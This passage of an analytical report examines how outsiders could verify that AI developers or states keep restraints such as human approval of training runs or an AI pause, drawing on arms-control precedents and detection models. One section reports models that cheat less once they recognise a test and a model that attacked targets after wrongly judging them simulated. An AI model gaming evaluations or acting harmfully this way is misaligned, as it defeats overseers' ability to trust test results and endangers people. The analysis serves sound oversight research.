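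The strength of this method depends on how many people know about the breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach within a year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. With ten people, it would be 10 per cent. Turning off an approval requirement could take fewer than ten people, and the purpose of the breach is to have agents do work that people used to do or check. The method is therefore likely to weaken as AI research becomes more automated.

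National intelligence agencies can look for a breach without the holder's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also relies mainly on its members to supply key intelligence. But agencies may take years to find a breach. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman recount that outsiders discovered it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

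### Sealed records of a human decision

The most detailed proposal for proving human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can verify in advance that a weapon's software lacks an autonomous option. Armed forces would find an inspection of the code far too intrusive, and they could load a different version afterwards. The scheme instead checks each attack after it has happened:

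1. The control station records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program takes the part of the recording that leads up to and includes the order to attack. From it the program computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit.
3. A "glass box" stores the hash and the time of the order. The name reflects that the design of its hardware and software is public.
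4. The station sends this code and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs the moment of firing.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes. The state keeps the recordings.
6. If a question arises later, the organisation asks for a recording and computes its hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

The two boxes' records can be checked against each other. An order logged after the shot cannot have caused it, and a shot with no matching order would suggest that the weapon fired on its own. The codes reveal nothing about tactics, so even an enemy who stole them from the organisation's database would learn little. In this respect the scheme answers the objection that transparency threatens security.

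*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), which restates the case for a wider audience, argues that a treaty could require human control of every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and that inspectors could check this with adequate certainty. Armed forces already routinely record remote attacks, so the additional cost would be negligible. Inspectors would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious, for example because a weapon had reacted too fast for a person or a swarm had split into more groups than the available operators could have directed. States would hand over recordings once these had lost their military value, probably after some months and not much more than a year.

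Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. Some methods are fairly obvious. A hash proves that a recording has not changed since it was sealed, but a state could stage the recording before sealing it. It could also keep unregistered weapons with no glass box. The 2013 paper admits that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, since one operator could borrow another's key.

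Proving that a person weighed the decision is harder than proving that the records are genuine. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to use human judgement, with enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Even a genuine approval log or recording of hands on a console shows only that someone pressed a button.

The records could still give indirect evidence of judgement. If an operator approved 300 targets in an hour, the time stamps would show an average of 12 seconds for each. Inspectors could also count how often operators refused a suggestion, or check whether they looked at the images before deciding. These patterns can expose careless approval on a large scale, but they are much less informative about a single decision. A state that knew about the test could also tell its operators to wait longer before approving.

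A similar scheme could cover AI research. Before a large training run, the developer would seal a record of the proposal, the material the approver read and the approval, and send the record's hash to an outside body. Like the glass box on the weapon, the chips would need to log independently when a run began. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually keep such logs, but they describe serious unsolved problems, including the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Until those features work, an outsider could confirm that the approvals on file were genuine but might never learn of a run that had no approval.

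### Why tests of the model are weaker evidence

Evaluators can also test the AI system itself, for instance by giving an agent a chance to act without permission. This can indicate how the agent would behave with less supervision, and so how much an outsider should worry about gaps in the logs. The evidence is weaker when the model can distinguish the test from real use. The test also can't show whether a company has dropped its approval rule, because that rule restrains the company's staff.

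UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) predicted, partly from 25 interviews with experts, that this kind of oversight would erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December the institute's tests of unreleased models showed this happening, in some respects faster than expected.

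Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits, and a judge looked for cases where the model's awareness of being tested influenced a choice it made. This happened in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

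A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can greatly reduce cheating. In a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

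These figures show that a clean test result can be much weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. Suppose an evaluator sees no shortcuts in ten runs. A model that cheated 34 per cent of the time would produce this result in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so the evaluator could reasonably rule out that rate of cheating. If the same model recognised the test and cheated only 7 per cent of the time, it would produce ten clean runs almost half the time.

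In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They reran the situation from the AISI incident in simulation after it happened. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

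### Putting a probability on detection

Average detection time is a poor measure because it leaves out breaches that nobody ever finds. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), which models the use of bait to catch disloyal insiders, finds that the average delay among detected cases rises the longer monitoring continues, because the average then includes later discoveries. A better measure is the probability of detecting a breach by a given date.

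For each method, let *c* be the chance that it covers the route the violator takes, and let *r* be the monthly chance that it then produces evidence others will act on. The chance of detection by month *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *c* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ]

If the methods work independently, multiplying their chances of failure gives the chance that all of them miss the breach. The table applies this to a developer that secretly stops requiring approval for large training runs. The values of *c* and *r* are invented.

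| Method | *c* | *r* | By month 3 | By month 6 | By month 12 | By month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records with audits | 50% | 30% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Whistleblowers | 60% | 5% | 9% | 16% | 28% | 42% |
| Intelligence | 30% | 5% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| At least one of these | | | 41% | 57% | 68% | 77% |

The combined chance of detection cannot exceed 86 per cent, however long others wait, because some routes escape all three methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the IAEA's target for detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material at about 90 per cent. Doubling the monthly chance of detection through sealed records would raise the twelve-month figure only from 68 to 69 per cent. Extending those records to cover 80 per cent of possible routes would raise it to 87 per cent. In this example, an inspector would gain far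 more by finding unlogged systems than by reading the existing logs faster.

It is generous to assume that the detection methods are independent, because a small, secretive team could evade auditors, whistleblowers and spies at once. A cautious analyst can use the detection rate of the best single method as the lower figure, which puts the chance of detection by month twelve at 49 to 68 per cent.

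The monthly chances also depend on what others would accept as proof. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. If governments would ignore a lone whistleblower until a second source confirmed the story, the 5 per cent in the table is too high.

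The same estimate shows how much a lack of evidence should reduce suspicion. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) warns that organisations underestimate disloyal insiders because they treat a lack of evidence of disloyalty as proof that there is none. The American agencies, by contrast, gave almost no weight in 2002 to the lack of evidence against Iraq. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer broke its rule a year ago. If monitoring had a 68 per cent chance of exposing such a breach by now, a year without evidence should reduce that suspicion to about 7 per cent. If monitoring had only a 10 per cent chance, the suspicion should fall only to about 18 per cent.

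## Comparing the time a breach needs with the time others need to respond

Even near-certain detection is useless if the evidence comes too late. Others can take away a violator's gain only if

detection time + response time < time to advantage

Subtracting the time others need to respond from the time a breach needs to produce an advantage gives the last day on which evidence of the breach would still be useful. The key measure is the chance of detecting the breach by that day.

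The table again covers the developer that secretly stops requiring approval for large training runs, with the same invented detection rates. It uses three values for the time to advantage from the earlier calculation. The longest is the middle case. The next assumes that a lead of three months is enough, and the shortest assumes that unsupervised research is twice as fast.

| Time to advantage | Chance of detection in time if the response takes 6 months | If it takes 3 months |
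|---|---|---|
| 20.5 months | 71% | 73% |
| 10.5 months | 51% | 61% |
| 6.5 months | 10% | 45% |

Halving the response time hardly matters against the slowest breach, but against the fastest it more than quadruples the chance of acting in time.

Response time includes the steps before the final action. In 1989 an American assessment of START, a nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. A government with good evidence of cheating can still spend months deciding how much it matters.

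### How nuclear safeguards set a deadline

The IAEA starts from the time a state would need to turn a given material into metal parts for a bomb. Direct-use material, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor, unlike indirect-use material such as natural uranium or ordinary reactor fuel. Direct-use material inside used reactor fuel takes longer to exploit because the fuel is highly radioactive and the state must reprocess it first.

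The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The timeliness goals, the agency's targets for detecting a sudden diversion, come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
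| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. The agency may accept longer goals in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

For metal, the IAEA's timeliness goal for detection is at least three times the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the metal into weapon parts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calls this puzzling because he finds the conversion time realistic. He calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state that matched this could finish its parts about three weeks before the detection deadline. The agency has not always met even these goals. FDD (2017), a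 Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met the timeliness goals for direct-use material at 85 per cent of facilities.

Cochran's more serious objection is that the goals cover detection but guarantee governments no time to act afterwards. Neither ten days nor a month would be long enough for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. The 2015 Iran agreement changed the other side of the inequality by lengthening the breakout time.

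The IAEA sets shorter deadlines for material closer to use in a bomb, and this approach would also suit AI. A developer that has already tested its agents unsupervised and needs only to change a setting is like a state holding bomb-grade metal. Inspectors could check less often on a developer that would have to retrain its model first, since it is more like a state with natural uranium.

### Plan A and the question of time

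*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026, applies arms control to AI on a large scale. It presents this course of action, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

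Such a pause is safe for each country only if that country can respond in time when the other secretly resumes work. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models how much time a country has to respond and how that time changes during the pause. He considers a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models, and the follower may then cheat. The leader keeps its position if it discovers the cheating and restarts before the follower catches up. Catch-up time therefore replaces time to advantage in the inequality.

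### Why a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

In the model the follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full version, *a* also rises as the follower gains computing power and better models to help with research.

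Once the leader stops, every step the follower takes leaves less to copy. Diffusion fades, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. If *a* is constant and the gap starts at *G*₀, it closes after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

Suppose the follower's own research covers one unit a month, the gap is 29.4 units, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower covers 4.9 units a month, so it is six months behind at that pace. With half the gap left, it covers fewer than three units a month, and near the end only about one. It therefore needs twelve months to catch up, twice its initial six-month lag.

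Gan takes both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's own judgements, then calculates how strong diffusion would have to be for both to hold. In the full version, diffusion would have to be 10.6 per cent of the gap a month, which supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. If diffusion is weaker than that, the leader has less time.

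The equation also suggests how a leader could gain time before an agreement starts. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by guarding algorithms better, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

During the pause neither side's models improve, but both sides keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. Because quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, research speed doubles every year.

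The effect is easiest to derive without diffusion. A follower *h* months behind has to repeat the research that the leader did in its last *h* months before the pause. Let the leader's research capacity be 1 when the pause begins, and let capacity grow at a rate *g*. The work to repeat is then

(1 − exp(−*gh*)) / *g*

Suppose the follower has *k* times the leader's capacity and starts cheating in month *d* of the pause. In *v* months it can do this much work:

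*k* × exp(*gd*) × (exp(*gv*) − 1) / *g*

Setting the two equal gives its catch-up time:

*v* = (1/*g*) × ln[1 + (1 − exp(−*gh*)) × exp(−*gd*) / *k*]

A follower must repeat the same amount of work no matter when it cheats, but exp(−*gd*) gets smaller every month because a follower that cheats later has more machines. The catch-up time therefore falls towards zero even if nobody has broken the agreement. For a follower with as much computing power as the leader, *k* is 1 and the formula gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 after a year and 1.2 after two.

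In the model, diffusion does not depend on computing power, so it slows the decline. Gan's main follower has much less computing power of its own, and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two.

A fixed deadline for detection would therefore fail. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is soon enough for a breach that starts on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower passed the leader 8.61 months after it started cheating. The IAEA's goals for detection time depend on the nuclear material involved, and the goals for an AI pause would have to become shorter as the pause goes on.

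### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

More intensive monitoring can make up for a shorter window, but both countries have to be willing to pay for it. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances.

| Outcome for one country | Value to it |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
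| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values follow from assumptions about what a country cares about. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Development also costs more than pausing.

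If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader restarts and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the leader would get only 0.6 by waiting. A follower that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is just enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the follower's average payoff to 2.5, which is what it would get by complying.

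With a shorter window, monitoring must produce evidence of an ongoing breach more often to reach that 32 per cent. The required average rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months, which is about 0.03 findings a month for a twelve-month window.

Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 covers 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the critical window, 6.89 months before rounding. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth, and the countries go back to racing.

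The follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. In month 18, the agreement is worth only slightly more to each country than a race (1.04 after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0), and in month 24 it would be worth only 0.70. The table shows how changing one assumption shifts the date when catch-up time reaches 6.89 months.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
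|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

A response that takes two months shortens the agreement by eight months. Matched safety research extends the agreement because a safer pause is worth more to both countries, so they will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. Gan lowers the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by about a third, based on a simulation. The game applies only up to 31.8 months because the pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a follower that cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

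Between countries with equal computing power, the 4.4-month window is too short from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could begin, but it would last only about five months by the formula above.

Plan A's pause lasts sixty months, longer than any date in the table. Gan's example freezes the leader when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, an earlier stage than in Plan A, so the dates are not a forecast for Plan A. But they suggest that such a long pause would need much cheaper monitoring, or a limit on the growth of computing power. If computing power doesn't grow, the catch-up time in the simplified formula stays at *h*/*k* months for as long as the pause lasts.

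### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The chances of catastrophe in the game are also much lower than in the scenario used for the rest of the model, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With that scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than restart, so its threat would deter nobody, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development is much safer, with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only to month 0.1. The month in which an agreement fails is therefore very uncertain. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, since it requires only that research capacity keeps growing while the gap stays fixed.

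The model's standard for monitoring is also low. A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a country that calculates as Gan assumes, but a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent, roughly the IAEA's target for a significant diversion, would take 0.19 findings a month with a twelve-month window, more than three times what either country would pay for. Many governments might refuse to rely on an agreement that is supportable under the model.

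Another omission probably makes the dates too late. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm to a country's security from transparency, which Coe and Vaynman describe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of checking AI agreements. In Gan's example, no agreement can start if monitoring costs 74 per cent more than assumed. Security harm three quarters as large as the cost of monitoring would therefore be enough to prevent a deal, if it rose in proportion to the amount of monitoring.

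Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In this game, a false alarm would make the leader end the agreement and restart for no reason. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's verification still depends on trust in declarations, inspectors, equipment and standards of evidence. He adds that Plan A is meant to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but that by its own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. If so, the cheaper monitoring that would extend the agreement may not be available when it starts.

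### The assumed lag and the measured gaps

Gan's six-month lag is close to some current measurements and twice as long as another. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) compares the best models anyone can download with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a larger gap than Raschka's three months for cybersecurity skills alone.

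A lag of three months rather than seven could make an agreement impossible. If the follower relies on diffusion as much as in the worked example, its catch-up time is twice its lag. A seven-month lag then gives the leader fourteen months, while a three-month lag gives it six. Six months is less than the critical window, so at Gan's baseline cost the countries could not begin an agreement.

None of these measurements shows how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, which determines how fast it would close the gap if the leader stopped. They also compare only released models, and a country's best unreleased model may be further ahead.

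The gap between closed and open-weight models also limits how long restraint by closed developers can be effective. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model in a harness that never asks for approval. Even if the leading companies keep people in charge of their best systems, at the current gap outsiders could run comparable models unsupervised about three to seven months later, although few would have enough computing power to do so on the same scale.

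### What changes when the restraint is on autonomy

Models can keep improving under a rule that people must approve important decisions, so a violator gains by moving faster than everyone else, not by reaching a fixed level of capability. The nearest case in *Agreements Have a Clock* is a pause between two equal countries, where any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. Whether the agreement can hold then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, an agreement can never hold at the baseline cost, but if it takes twelve months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

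The window can still shrink while everyone complies, because human approval may slow research by a larger factor as agents improve. In the earlier example, raising the violator's speed advantage from 30 to 60 per cent would cut the time to advantage from 20.5 months to 10.5. Observers therefore need to keep measuring how much approval slows research, as well as counting chips.

Diffusion may help the others, because they can copy the violator. Suppose they close a share *δ* of its lead each month. If the violator works *s* times as fast as they do, its lead levels off at (*s* − 1)/*δ* months. With Gan's rate of 10.6 per cent, a violator that is 30 per cent faster never gets more than about 2.8 months ahead. To build a six-month lead, it would have to be at least 64 per cent faster, and even at twice their speed it would need about nine and a half months. This calculation is optimistic, because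 a developer that hides a breach will probably hide its methods too, which would slow copying.

The response is the hardest part of Gan's game to apply to AI autonomy. In the game, the leader responds by restarting its own programme. The equivalent is for the other developers to drop their approval rules too, which could take anywhere from seconds to a few weeks. That would protect their competitive position, but no developer would still be restrained. If the rule was meant to keep people in control of AI research, an effective response has to make the violator stop, which could take much longer.

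Governments could try sanctions, a ban on chip sales or sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They expect it to remain stable only if countries can see into their rivals' projects and disrupt them. The threat would therefore protect a limit on computing power better than a rule on autonomy, because breaches of the autonomy rule are much harder to see.

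### Writing response time into an agreement

An agreement can guarantee part of the response time by requiring notice before a member leaves. The other members then learn of the departure immediately and have the whole notice period to prepare before that member is free to act. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

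Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model, like the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Finke reasons that a country that never signed, once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit, could build a data centre in as little as four months. A member that gave notice when construction started would be free of the limit by the time the data centre was ready.

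A four-month notice period for withdrawal is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. The length is a compromise, because a member facing an outside rival wants to be able to leave quickly, while the members that stay want a long warning. In Gan's example, a leader that needs one or two months to restart could prepare within the notice period. Finke warns that the period would need revising if companies learned to build data centres faster.

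Finke would also limit the agreement to five years at first, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit on the size of training runs. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Five years is a long time for a window that may be shrinking. However, Gan's dates do not apply directly, because Finke's agreement limits the size of training runs and does not stop all progress. Regular reviews within the five years could shorten the deadline for detection as computing power grows, or bring forward the end of the agreement if monitoring could no longer keep up.

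A notice period doesn't help against a secret breach, and it may not be enough to stop an open one. North Korea tested its first bomb more than three years after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. Other governments had far longer than the three months' notice the treaty requires, but they failed to prevent the test because they struggled to find an effective response whose consequences they were willing to accept.

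A developer could make a similar promise about autonomy by committing to give four months' public notice before it relaxes an approval rule. Changing the setting takes so little time that almost all the warning would come from the promise. Competitors and regulators could use the notice period to examine the developer's reasons and prepare a response. But the promise would itself be a policy-only restraint, and a developer willing to break the approval rule in secret would ignore it.

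## Weighing the incentives to cross the line or hold it

The more a party would gain by breaking a rule, the more closely others need to check that it complies. Nuclear history is partly reassuring, because about two thirds of the states that could have built a bomb never did. One reason may be that the ability to build one was already useful to them.

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it would have to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had a small reprocessing plant but had not yet built a bomb, so it could offer to go without one in return for peace.

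### How an unbuilt weapon can deter

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them to discourage an attack.

| Method | What the state threatens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build nuclear weapons | Egypt's president Nasser said in 1961 that his country would get them at any cost if Israel did |
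| Delayed attack | To build a bomb during a conflict and then use it | In 1999 American defence intelligence judged that Japan could make a crude device within a year |
| Doubt | To use a bomb that it may already have | In 1991 the American general leading the war against Iraq feared that it had one |

With all three methods, the punishment comes late, so an attacker may not think that far ahead, or may expect to win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready. A leader may also care little about a penalty that a successor will have to face.

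Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that makes it, so rivals may doubt that it would follow through. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japan's airspace in 2006, for example, nobody would have believed a Japanese threat to build a bomb in response. The threat can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and a colleague counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered striking another country's nuclear plants.

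Fuhrmann argues that nuclear latency can still deter under certain conditions. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. The plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb, and knowing about it makes rivals consider that the state might build one. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as fast as Argentina, but it had no active plant, and there is no sign that other governments worried about a Belgian bomb. The stakes must also be high enough to make building a weapon worthwhile for the state.

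The remaining condition is restraint, because a threat to build a bomb works only if the rival believes the state will not build one anyway. States can show restraint by complying with the NPT and by avoiding work that has no civil use, such as preparing a test site. Showing restraint makes a preventive attack less likely, but it weakens deterrence by doubt, which depends on rivals thinking the state might already have a bomb.

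Many specialists are unconvinced. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought latency would only invite instability, and the strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Fuhrmann himself expects the benefits to be small and unreliable, and in a talk he adds that latency helps little against a fast invasion unless the state is within days of a bomb.

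### Testing the theory on pairs of rivals

Fuhrmann tested whether latency brings influence by examining pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were, then looked at how that similarity changed after one of them gained a working plant.

Latent states differ from other states in many ways, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs resemble the pairs in which a state became latent. He then applied difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the comparison pairs from the change among the pairs with a newly latent state. If agreement rose by ten points among pairs with a newly latent state and by four among similar pairs without one, the estimated effect of latency would be six points.

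The same kind of plant had opposite effects depending on what its owner meant to do with it. The two rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike when the new latent state had a restrained programme, and this effect lasted at least six years. They became 10 to 32 per cent less alike when the state was racing to build a bomb.

*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann, 2024) extends the statistical analysis to deadly military disputes, international crises and the number of American troops stationed in a country. Restrained latent states had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops. States with unrestrained programmes deterred conflict less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

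These results are suggestive but not conclusive. Votes at the United Nations are an indirect sign of influence, and two rivals may vote more alike for reasons unrelated to either one's plants. A government that chooses restraint may also have already wanted better relations, and matching can only correct for differences the researcher has measured.

Fuhrmann also recorded what latent states did, but the theory depends on what their rivals believed. Even within Israel's government, officials have disagreed about Iran's intentions. He therefore treats the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

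Other research finds that latent states are also more likely to start military disputes. *When personalism matters* (2024) uses data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 to estimate the chance that one starts a military dispute with the other in a given year. For a typical pair, the chance rises by about 40 per cent, from about 1.5 in 10,000 to 2.1 in 10,000, if the potential attacker is latent. The proposed explanation is that states take more risks when they feel protected by their latency.

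The increase is mainly due to dictatorships in which one leader faces no effective check from colleagues or voters. On a 0-to-1 scale of personal rule, the effect of latency was statistically detectable only above about 0.66. The evidence for latent states as a whole is weaker, because the result barely held when the analysis accounted for lasting differences between pairs of states. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether latent states start more disputes.

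In the same analysis, latent states were less likely to be attacked, which supports Fuhrmann. The two sets of results are compatible, since latency could both protect a state and make its leader bolder. They suggest that when policy is the only restraint, the benefits of holding back depend on others believing in that restraint, and that a party whose leader answers to nobody deserves less trust.

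### When more capability makes a promise weaker

In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studies states that used nuclear latency to win concessions from the United States. Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted while it sought the return of Okinawa, and North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to make plutonium for weapons unless it received energy aid. Such a state has to convince Washington that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will not if its demand is met.

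Arms control specialists call this promise assurance, which more generally means a believable promise that a restraint will hold if others leave its holder alone. Volpe argues that as a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more credible but its assurance becomes harder to provide. A state therefore has the most leverage at a middle level of capability, which in his cases was the ability to produce fissile material. New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, a summary of Volpe's 2023 book of the same name, describes this trade-off as the reason more power often makes such pressure less effective. The book tests the idea on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

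The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off. Others gain from meeting a state's demand to the extent that doing so lowers the chance that the state builds a bomb.

| Programme | Chance of a bomb if others refuse | Chance if they agree | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| Able to make bomb material | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Nearly complete | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

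A nearly complete nuclear programme is the most threatening, but other states have little reason to make concessions to a government that will probably build the bomb anyway.

Fuhrmann accepts that assurance is difficult for advanced states but thinks Volpe overstates the problem. Germany and Japan, for example, have reassured most governments while accepting inspections and visibly avoiding the later steps to a weapon. If Fuhrmann is right, assurance fails only when outsiders can no longer tell whether a state has stopped or is continuing.

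A developer whose agents already work well alone is probably beyond that point. Its threat to drop its approval rule is very credible, because doing so would be quick and profitable. Its assurance that it will keep the rule is weak, because it has no visible step left to refrain from, whereas Japan can refrain from building a nuclear test site. Supervised and unsupervised agents look almost the same from outside, so rivals may assume that the developer has already dropped the rule or soon will.

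Such a developer therefore gets deterrence by doubt without trying. The main drawback is that a rival that suspects a secret breach has a reason to break its own rule first. A state whose armed forces could run their systems without human approval is in the same position, and its secrecy increases the doubt.

A less capable developer is on the other side of the curve. If its agents still fail at most tasks, its promise to supervise them is believable but worth little. The promise may be both valuable and believable for only a short period. A very capable developer could still return to the middle of the curve without making its models worse. For example, it could let an outside body hold the key that starts large training runs, so that breaking the rule would take longer and leave evidence.

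### What a powerful state could do to be believed

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it moved far ahead in AI. Other governments might fear that the United States would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the lasting ability to get its way on every important matter. Patell and Guest are unsure that this is possible, but a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might attack before the United States gained the advantage. They therefore want the United States to show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if it could do so easily.

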